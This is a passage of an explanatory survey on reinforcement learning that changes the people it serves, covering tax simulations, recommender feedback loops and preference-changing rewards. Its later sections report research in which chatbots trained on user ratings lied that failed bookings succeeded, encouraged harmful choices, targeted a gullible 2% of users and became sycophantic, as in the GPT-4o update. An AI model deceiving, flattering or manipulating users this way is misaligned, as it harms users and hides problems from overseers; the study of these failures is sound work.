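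Much of the mismatch comes from trade. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although their own incomes are far below that bracket. The formula assumes that people's responses don't affect one another. The agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets.

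Zheng and colleagues say that their approach doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique, because the agents adapt to every new policy. That is true inside the simulation, but applying the results to a real economy requires assuming that real people have the agents' goals, options and skill at pursuing them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on how one measures welfare and on people responding only in ways the simulation includes. The simulated agents can't emigrate or hide income, for example. Zheng and colleagues describe the work as a first step that isn't ready for real policy.

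### Language models as taxpayers

Several later simulations use language models to make the taxpayers more varied. In *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025), households use a language model to interpret economic news before they decide how much to work and save. *AgentEconomist* (2026) gives each simulated person a profile from American household survey data and lets them reason about unfamiliar policies, such as a universal basic income.

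*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for both the workers and the planner that sets their tax rates. Each of the 100 workers is a copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, given a description of an invented person based on census data, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers choose their hours. Another copy of the model acts as the planner and can move each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points a year. The models learn only from the record of past results in their prompts, and their weights don't change.

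In these experiments, the planner did better when workers had more time to adjust to each tax schedule. It reached 62% of the best achievable welfare when a tax year lasted 8 steps, 65% with 16 steps, 85% with 64, and 90% with 128 or 256. The workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new schedule, so in shorter years the planner evaluated each schedule while their behaviour was still changing.

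Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract to improve on Saez's solutions, but their main comparison shows the opposite. With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over current American rates, while a tuned version of Saez's approach raised it by 114%. They found the tuned schedule by searching around the planner's own, so the planner had not reached the best schedule.

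They also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and set taxes that left the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with these changes.

Language models can respond to a policy that nobody has tried, which a model that only imitates past behaviour can't be relied on to do. But their responses reflect what people wrote under past policies, and none of these results shows that real workers would change their hours the same way.

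### Rules tested on human players

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested learned redistribution rules on people playing for real money. The game has four players and ten rounds. One player starts each round with 10 coins and the other three with the same number or fewer. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule then divides the fund among the players.

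Under equal sharing, a player who contributes one coin gets 0.4 back while the other three gain 1.2 between them, so contributions decline over time. Another rule, which the paper calls *liberal egalitarian*, pays each player according to the fraction of their coins they contribute. If the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything, each gets 6.4 back. The three poorer players gain 4.4 each, but the richest loses 3.6 and so has little reason to contribute.

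Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, including how they vote. They then used a policy gradient method to find the redistribution rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the rule on new groups of people, added the results to the training data, and repeated the process.

In the main experiments, 2,508 people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, and then voted on which to use in a final game:

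| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back their own contribution, plus growth | 60.8% |
| Payment by fraction contributed | 54.5% |

The learned rule mostly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When starting wealth was most unequal, it got 47.4% of the vote against the third rival and had no reliable advantage. In a separate test with 244 players, 63.3% preferred it to rules applied by people who had trained for the task and were paid for every vote they won.

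Another experiment trained the rule on rational players that maximised their own winnings, instead of on imitated humans. This rule favoured the three poorer players, who hold most of the votes. But when real people played under it, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitated humans. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two rules did equally well.

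Neither way of modelling people is safe by itself. Rational players can adapt to any rule, but real people may not behave like them. Imitated players behave realistically under the rules in their training data, but they may not respond to new rules as people would, which is the Lucas critique. Testing each new rule on people and retraining on the results addresses both problems, at least when the experiment is a ten-round game with small stakes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a planner trained on imitated players allocates a shared resource to people, who can return it with interest or keep it.

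### When the population is very large

Solving a separate decision problem for each of a million borrowers is impossible. *Mean-field control* replaces the individuals with their distribution m, where m(x) is the share of people in condition x, such as a particular credit score. The distribution becomes the state, and it changes according to

m′(x′) = Σ m(x) b(c | x, m, a) P(x′ | x, c, m, a)

Here a is the bank's action, b is the probability that someone in condition x makes choice c, and the sum runs over all x and c. If people follow a fixed rule b, the bank faces an ordinary MDP with the population as its state. If they respond optimally instead, b must be the best rule for each person given how the distribution will evolve, and the distribution must evolve as it would if everyone followed b. A leader who sets policy for such a population plays a *Stackelberg mean-field game*. Mi and colleagues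 cite work from 2025 that treats macroeconomic policy this way.

The approximation works best under four conditions:

- People in the same condition are interchangeable.
- They affect one another only through the distribution, not through particular friends or neighbours.
- Nobody is big enough to change the distribution alone.
- Their luck is independent.

The error then shrinks like 1/√N for N people. A recession violates the last condition because it hits everyone at once, so it has to be part of the state. A large firm violates the third. It might produce less this year to get a lower tax rate next year, while a single worker among millions has no such incentive.

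Large populations can also be easier to learn about, because sudden changes in individual behaviour average out. If each taxpayer stops cheating at a different audit rate, and these rates are spread evenly between 5% and 15%, raising the audit rate by one percentage point within that range reduces the share of taxpayers who cheat by 10 percentage points. The population's response therefore has a finite sensitivity, even though each taxpayer's behaviour jumps.

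The same averaging can hide what happens to a minority. Suppose 10,000 people each have an 80% chance of repaying a loan. The overall repayment rate then typically varies by about 0.4 percentage points through luck. If the chance falls to 40% in a group of 100 people, the overall rate also falls by 0.4 points, and the bank can't tell this drop from random variation. If the bank measured the group separately, it would see a fall of 40 points, about ten times the group's usual random variation.

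The bank could track a separate distribution for each group, but the random variation in a group of 100 is 4 points, so the approximation is less accurate for minority members. Dividing the population further, for example by age and region, makes the groups even smaller. And if minority members depend on a few local lenders or on one another, the average person in their group doesn't represent any of them well.

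### Several learners, one environment

Most borrowers can also go to another bank, and that bank may be learning too. Sahitaj and colleagues study several learners whose policies together change a shared environment. Their two kinds of equilibrium correspond to the stable and optimal policies of a single learner. At a *performatively stable equilibrium*, no bank could do better by changing only its own policy if borrowers stayed as they are now. At a *Nash equilibrium*, no bank could do better by changing only its own policy, even after borrowers have responded to the change.

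The results cover *Markov potential games*. In these games, when one learner changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as a single function shared by all the learners, called the potential. Some models of traffic congestion have this property. Learners who improve their own values one at a time can't return to an earlier joint policy, because each improvement raises the potential. With performative effects, however, the potential function itself changes with the joint policy.

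If the environment responds smoothly, a stable equilibrium always exists. From there, a learner that anticipates the response can gain at most δ times the size of its change of policy, where

δ = (ω_r + γω_p√S/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

for S states and sensitivities ω_r for rewards and ω_p for transitions. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, δ is about 2.9. A change of size 1, such as moving half the probability from one action to another in two states, could then gain up to 2.9, out of a maximum value of 10.

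The learners don't have to coordinate. With ordinary policy gradients, the guarantee leaves an error that more training doesn't reduce. With natural policy gradients, which multiply each action's probability by a factor that grows with its advantage, the error goes to zero as long as every learner gives its best actions some minimum probability. Natural policy gradients were also generally more robust in simulations. When a simulated response overrode the learners' actions 15% of the time, the algorithms reached a region of stable policies but could keep oscillating inside it.

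Mandal extends the distinction between local and global stability to several learners. If each learner runs Hedge independently, a mixture of their joint policies becomes locally stable in any game, however the environment responds, and the bound doesn't get worse with more learners. But the mixture pairs policies from the same round, so two banks that wanted to deploy it would need some coordination to draw the same round number.

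Global stability is harder to reach, even if the environment's rules are fixed. Mandal shows this with a version of the courier example in which a second player decides which turn is safe. For potential games, Mandal proves that independent gradient learning brings the global gap down to at most

8κ√(2Sn) ε_L

for n learners. Here ε_L is the sensitivity of the potential, and κ measures how much more often a changed policy might visit some state than the current one does. With ten states, five learners and ε_L = 0.01, the bound is 0.8 if κ = 1, but 8 if κ = 10. For γ = 0.9 the maximum value is 10, so the second bound guarantees very little.

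### When uncoordinated fairness backfires

*Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues, 2024) studies universities or employers that choose from the same applicants. All applicants rank the institutions in the same order, so the top one chooses first. Each institution wants applicants with high scores and a minority share of its places close to a target. If admitting more minority applicants encourages more to apply the next year, and both groups have the same distribution of scores, the minority's share of applicants reaches the target without the institutions coordinating.

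The result can reverse if only *role models*, the people with the highest scores in each institution, encourage new applicants. Suppose 250 of 1,000 applicants are from the minority, three institutions have 100, 50 and 200 places, and each gives 40% of its places to minority applicants. The top half of each intake by score are role models.

1. The first institution admits the best 40 minority applicants and the best 60 from the majority. Of its 50 role models, 12.5 on average are from the minority, the same share as among applicants.
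2. It has now taken the top 16% of the minority but only the top 8% of the majority. Everyone the second institution admits from the majority therefore has a higher score than anyone it admits from the minority, and all 25 of its role models are from the majority.
3. At the third institution, only about 2.5 of the 100 role models are from the minority.

Altogether, about 9% of the role models are from the minority, compared with 25% of the applicants. With the step size from Puranik and colleagues' simulations, the minority's share of applicants falls from 25% to about 17% in one year. If the institutions had admitted the highest-scoring applicants, the share would have stayed at 25%.

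In their simulations of this case, the minority's share also fell steadily when each institution acted alone. A central coordinator that maximised the institutions' combined objectives could bring the share close to the target, although Puranik and colleagues call its early decisions undesirable in the real world. In the example, one such decision could be to have the third institution admit all 140 minority applicants and the other two admit none. About 36% of the role models would then be from the minority and the minority's share of applicants would rise, but the two most popular institutions would have no minority students.

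Another option is to help more of the admitted students succeed. If every admitted student becomes a role model, the minority's share rises even without coordination. Puranik and colleagues have no data on how applicants respond. They also note that institutions that coordinate their admissions could be accused of collusion.

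## What should the reward be when the policy changes what people want?

If a policy changes what people want, as a video platform's recommendations might, someone has to decide whose wishes count, even if the learner is perfect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences whether it respects their agency or shapes what they come to want.

### An MDP in which the person changes too

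Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a *dynamic-reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, for this situation:

M = (S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ})

S and A are the usual sets of states and actions. Each θ in Θ is a *cognitive state*, meaning everything about a person that affects how they rate the AI's behaviour, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that the person in cognitive state θ gives to the step from s to s′ under action a.

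Each of a person's cognitive states comes with a rating of every step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what a bartender should serve them once they are drunk, and they may disagree with those views when drunk.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. His ratings per step are:

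| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts out | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over two steps, the system has four possible plans. Bob's initial preferences are the ones he has at the start, and his final preferences are the ones he has at the end. Under current preferences, Bob rates each step by the preferences he has at that step.

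| Plan | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone twice | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Show, then leave alone | −90 | −200 | −90 |
| Leave alone, then show | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Show twice | −200 | 0 | 200 |

Showing him conspiracy theories twice ranks last by his initial preferences, second by his current ones and first by his final ones. If the interaction lasts three steps or more, showing them every time also ranks first by his current preferences. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the preferences the person would have in every cognitive state they could reach.

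Enlarging the state solved the two-state lender's problem, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity here. With θ in the state, the transition rule is fixed and the standard methods work, but somebody still has to choose which θ to use to rate each step. If they use the current θ, the obvious choice, then over three or more steps the system will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates the nudge at −100. When energised, she rates it at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no formula that uses only the ratings and the transition rule can produce both recommendations.

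Revising the ratings could start an endless contest between the two versions of Bob. One could argue that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the time he would spend as one. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings in reply. Adding up the ratings also assumes that ten points mean the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute.

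Even if people have one true set of preferences behind the changing ones, as another objection holds, Carroll and colleagues see no practical way to measure it. People's feedback also reflects temptation, mood and false beliefs, so recovering the true preferences would require an accurate model of human error.

### Eight candidate objectives

The paper compares eight objectives. Most of them add up the reward R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over time and differ only in the θ they use. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy optimal for it makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have under inaction.

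The table gives the best policy for Bob, for Diana, and for Derek, who is based on an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. His AI assistant can either motivate him to pursue this ambition or do nothing. All three start in their original cognitive states, and Bob's and Diana's interactions last at least three steps.

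| Objective | Who rates each step | Show Bob conspiracies? | Push Derek into poetry? | Nudge Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final | The person at the end | Yes | Until the last step | Yes |
| Initial | The person at the start | No | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts | The person they would be by then without the AI | No | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, if the AI doesn't alter their development | No | No | No |
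| Myopic | The current person, one step ahead | No | Yes | No |
| Privileged | One cognitive state chosen by the designer | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| ParetoUD | All reachable cognitive states, each with a veto | No | No | No |

Every objective in the table has the same result for Bob and Diana, except the privileged objective, where the designer can choose differently in each case. Any other objective that permits the change Diana would later welcome also permits the manipulation of Bob.

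The *real-time* objective creates an influence incentive whenever people, once changed, give high enough ratings for long enough. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

The *final* objective creates an even stronger incentive to change what people want, because it ignores their earlier preferences. In Bob's case, a single step is enough, since Bob the conspiracy theorist rates that step at 100, while the original Bob would have rated inaction at 10. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings, resembles this objective when people compare answers after reading them, since an answer that merely persuades the rater earns the same reward as one that deserves the rating.

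The *initial* objective removes the incentive to influence people only in some cases. Under it, the AI pushes Derek into a life that he rates at −10 per step once he is living it. The objective can also prevent desirable change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the best policy under this objective keeps him one, and turns him back into one if he recovers by chance.

Periodically asking people for their preferences may not help. Suppose the system asks Bob every month and optimises for his latest answer. If he starts as his original self, it leaves him alone and he gives the same answer next month. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it shows him more theories and he asks for more. In both cases, retraining converges and Bob is satisfied.

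The *natural shifts* objective accounts for changes that would happen to people anyway, but does not reward the AI for helping them improve beyond that. It can still give the AI an incentive to influence people, as it does with Derek, whose ambition would last if the AI did nothing. The *constrained real-time* objective rules out all influence, so it also blocks any wanted change that needs the AI's help. In most of the paper's examples, it permits only inaction.

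The *myopic* objective removes the incentive to invest in future satisfaction but leaves some other incentives to influence people. The *privileged* objective evaluates outcomes using the preferences a person has in one cognitive state. It leads to good behaviour if the designer picks a good state, but deciding which state is good is the original problem. This objective can also lead people away from the chosen state, as when the AI follows ambitious Derek's wishes and he becomes unhappy Derek.

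*ParetoUD* is the paper's own proposal. It requires

V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where V_θ(π) is the expected total rating of policy π by θ. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't improve by one cognitive state's ratings without getting worse by another's. This allows influence that every version of the person approves of. But a version that only manipulation could produce also gets a veto. If an AI could talk someone into distrusting doctors, for example, it might not be allowed to suggest a check-up, because the version who distrusts doctors would object.

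### How far ahead should the learner plan?

With real-time rewards, always showing Bob conspiracy theories gives a total reward of 100(H − 2) over H steps, and leaving him alone gives 10H. Influencing him therefore gives a higher total if the interaction lasts at least three steps. If the interaction never ends and future ratings are discounted, influencing him gives a higher total when the discount factor is above 0.55.

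Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for deterministic problems in which the person can change once and can't change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. Reward lost while changing the person can increase the horizon needed, but it can't prevent the incentive.

A short horizon has the opposite problem. Clickbait earns extra clicks today but makes people distrust the platform later, so a learner that looks only one step ahead chooses it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon could also lead the learner to get people addicted, which takes many steps to do and to increase the reward.

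A longer horizon therefore protects people from delayed harm only if they will later rate it as harm. Users who feel cheated by clickbait click less, and a learner with a longer horizon takes that into account. But if the policy has changed users' standards, they may give it excellent ratings, and a longer horizon then makes matters worse.

Lengthening the horizon can create an incentive to influence people and then remove it. In one of the paper's examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, then 8, and one less each step after that. Influence earns more in total only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive to influence.

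Very short horizons remove some incentives to influence people. A learner that plans only three steps ahead can't discover a form of influence that takes five, and it won't give up reward early on if it can't recover the loss in time. But shortening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive for influence that takes effect and raises reward within a single step, such as clickbait or a persuasive answer that the user rates straight after reading.

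### Recommenders that change their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that it is hard to make a learner fully myopic. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. They call the incentive to make users more predictable *hidden* if the learning algorithm wouldn't act on it even with unlimited training.

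In one test, Krueger and colleagues had learners choose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds a full point to the next, so a learner with a discount factor of 0 should always defect. Ordinary policy gradient learners almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner still optimised only its immediate reward, but those that had cooperated in the previous round now had higher scores, so the selection step was more likely to keep and copy them.

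Q-learning failed the test without any selection in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, again with a discount factor of 0. It usually repeats its last action, so its records mix the effect of this round's choice with that of the last one. The two-state lender had the reverse problem, where a patient learner that couldn't see the state became myopic.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Each article it promotes makes readers more interested in that topic, and readers who like the top article come back more often. With population-based training, the service learned to predict clicks accurately sooner, but its readers' interests changed faster and further. Once its predictions were more than 60% accurate, it also changed readers more than the version without population-based training did at the same accuracy. After a few hundred steps, usually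 only one type of reader was left. The readers' responses were built into the simulation, so the result is evidence that the selection in population-based training makes readers' interests change more, but not that real readers respond this way.

The proposed fix, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes its users, a different learner gets the benefit. It worked in the simple tests but not in the news service. This matters for real platforms because a firm also runs a selection step when it keeps whichever version of a model does best in a user trial.

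In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users choose more predictably when their preferences are near 80° or 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards preferences that the available content easily satisfies.

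The study scores each recommender by engagement under the preferences users actually develop. It also rates the same content by users' initial preferences and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised recommenders maximise the sum of all three scores.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
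| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender moved users far from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's engagement fell by 30%, a drop the paper calls slight but a company might consider large. The penalised versions scored better in the last two columns partly because their training objective included those scores.

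A real platform can't observe its users' preferences, so the study also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices. A penalised recommender trained only on users simulated by this network scored a total of 15.5 when tested on the "true" users, compared with 16.1 for one trained on the true users directly. The network ranked the recommenders correctly, but it badly underestimated the damage done by an unpenalised recommender, predicting a total of 7.2 when the true total was 3.4.

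There is evidence that recommendations affect real people's judgments. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites 2013 work in which recommendations pulled consumers' ratings towards the system's predictions, and a 2019 randomised field experiment in which the recommender's design changed the diversity of sales. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews findings that recommenders can widen what each person explores while concentrating overall demand on fewer items. But sales and viewing figures are only indirect evidence of changed preferences, because people also choose differently when they see different options.

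Generative models add another feedback loop because they produce content as well as select it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a system whose outputs change what users like. Users then keep the outputs they now prefer, and the next version trains on those. In such a loop, the model's outputs and users' preferences could match increasingly well without either getting closer to what users originally wanted.

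### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and other language models played the users. In each round the chatbot talked to these simulated users, collected their ratings and trained on the results, which is a form of repeated retraining.

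The study covered four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different starting prompts:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
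- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten turns, the chatbot's behaviour got no worse, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

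Only the advice conversations come close to changing what someone wants. In the other conversations, the chatbot mostly exploits wishes or blind spots that users already have. A platform can get misleading ratings without changing anyone's preferences, so preventing preference change alone would leave much of this behaviour in place.

In another experiment, only some therapy users rewarded harmful answers, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were just 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful answers, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. It also did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

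Such a small share is enough because personalisation lets the chatbot target susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer gains one point with them and loses one point with anyone else. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, giving harmful answers will lose it 0.96 points per user on average. If it can, it can give harmful answers only to susceptible users and gain a point with each, however few there are.

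Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The chatbot scored better on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so the remedy mainly made the problem harder to notice. Those tests weren't very sensitive even without the remedy. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same after the harmful training as before it.

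The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In other settings, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

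The study used only simulated users, which were designed to reward bad answers, so it doesn't measure how common such users are. But its 2% result suggests that the problem can arise even when they are uncommon.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

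The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

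OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and people who got the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have supported the testers. The trial wasn't an independent check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, namely whether users liked the answers.

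OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of. But a system can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing its users, so this remedy runs into the conflict over the planning horizon. In its later account, OpenAI proposes more robust safeguards, such as letting concerns about the model's behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good.

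Sycophancy has sources other than user ratings. In the political conversations of Williams and colleagues, the chatbot already agreed with users a great deal before it was trained on their ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison in which 11 models protected the user's self-image more than people did, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with the user, whichever party the user was. The comparison also found that datasets of human preferences reward this behaviour.

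Researchers are trying to find out where in training sycophancy arises. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks several measures of sycophancy across the stages of training, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how a model's tendency to endorse false beliefs changes as training optimises a learned reward more strongly.

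Some users respond to flattery by leaving. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped conversing with chatbots and used them only for practical tasks, and at least one user who wrote that loneliness leads people to accept the flattery. These departures can distort average ratings. Suppose 60 of 100 users like flattery and approve of 90% of answers, while the other 40 approve of 40%. The average approval rate is 70%. If half of the second group leaves, the average rises to 77.5%, even though no one has changed their mind and the chatbot has not improved.

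### Remedies and their weak points

The 2022 recommender study by Carroll and colleagues *penalises change from a baseline*. The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. If it is users' initial preferences, every change is penalised, including what people learn from good arguments. Using the preferences users would develop under random recommendations allows for some change, but a random feed also shapes its users and is a poor model of free development. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values also shift across whole societies through cultural drift and generational change. If nearly everyone uses the same few systems, there is no unaffected group to show how values would have shifted without them.

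The study's measure of change also misses changes in how much users like items that aren't recommended, because it only compares how much they like the recommended items under their actual and their baseline preferences. If a platform shows someone only sport until they lose interest in politics, but they still like sport as much as before, the measured change is zero.

*Excluding the path through preferences* means optimising as if the system's actions couldn't affect what people want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates this with an agent whose shortest route is blocked by a person standing on a riverside path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent plans as if the person's position couldn't change, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the longer route. In a recommender, people's preferences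 correspond to the person's position.

This avoids one fault of a baseline penalty, because the system isn't rewarded for stopping people from changing their minds. But it isn't penalized for changing them by accident either. If outraged posts get slightly more clicks today, the system shows them for that reason alone, and its users may still become angrier. The approach is safe only if accidental effects are mostly harmless. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that the simulated recommender in the path-specific paper doesn't meet this condition.

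*Asking people how they want to change* would give weight to goals such as exercising more or arguing less. The DR-MDP framework would need to be extended to do this, because its rewards evaluate what happens in the world, not the change from one cognitive state to another. Deciding when to ask is harder. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Holding her to the first instruction would stop her from changing her mind, but letting her cancel it would mean she can't use the assistant to hold herself to a plan.

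Waiting until people's answers settle doesn't necessarily help. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people who made moral choices over several sessions. Some became more consistent and took fewer features of each case into account. If they had worked out what mattered to them, an AI should follow their later answers, but perhaps not if they had stopped reading carefully. Their choices alone don't show which happened.

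*Independent welfare measures* evaluate the system by outcomes other than user approval, such as whether users sleep well, stay out of debt or keep their friends. Similarly, a lender could be evaluated by its borrowers' wealth instead of the share of loans it approves. This approach works best where almost everyone agrees on what counts as harm. For example, a chatbot that encourages drug use would score badly on any reasonable welfare measure, even if its users approved of it.

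When a policy changes people's politics, religion or ambitions, choosing a welfare measure for the reward means deciding how other people should live. On most welfare measures, Derek's unhappiness as a poet would count against pushing him into poetry, yet he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. Once a measure is part of the reward, the system also has an incentive to influence the measure, for instance by persuading people to report that they sleep well.

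Measures from people outside the conversation are harder to exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't single out the 2% who are easiest to fool and can only use tricks that work on annotators in general.

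## How can such a policy be tested when its errors fall on people?

The surest way to learn how borrowers respond to a new lending rule is to apply it to them, which will leave some of them worse off. A bank can reduce that harm by first studying old records or simulating the rule, but both methods rely on assumptions about how borrowers will respond that only live use can confirm.

### What a square-root bound permits

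Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a learner facing unknown dynamics can't be certain of meeting a fairness constraint during any finite period of live learning. Their guarantee for L-UCBFair limits the total violation over K episodes to a multiple of √K. If the multiplier is 1, the permitted total grows from 10 after 100 episodes to 100 after 10,000, while the permitted average per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

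For a harm that people can't recover from, such as losing a home, the total matters more than the average. An average chance of 1% over 10,000 episodes still means 100 expected cases. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that typical regret bounds imply only that the average chance of catastrophe goes to zero, and presents a method that brings the total chance to zero.

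Regret can also leave out lasting damage. In Yin and colleagues' analysis, the learner and the ideal policy start each episode from the same population. A simulator can restore the original population every time, but a real bank starts this year with borrowers already affected by last year's lending. If its experiments have ruined a neighbourhood's credit, the ideal policy also starts from that ruined credit, so the regret in later episodes doesn't include the damage.

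### One society with one history

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high rewards forever and which to low rewards forever. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here, and most guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error or start again.

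Their own learner asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and applies the answers to similar ones. Both its regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of time steps, T. When n numbers describe a situation, the regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as long for n = 1 and about 4 million times as long for n = 10. A bank would also struggle to find the right mentor, because even a loan officer experienced in judging individual applications has not seen how a region responds to a rule that no bank has tried.

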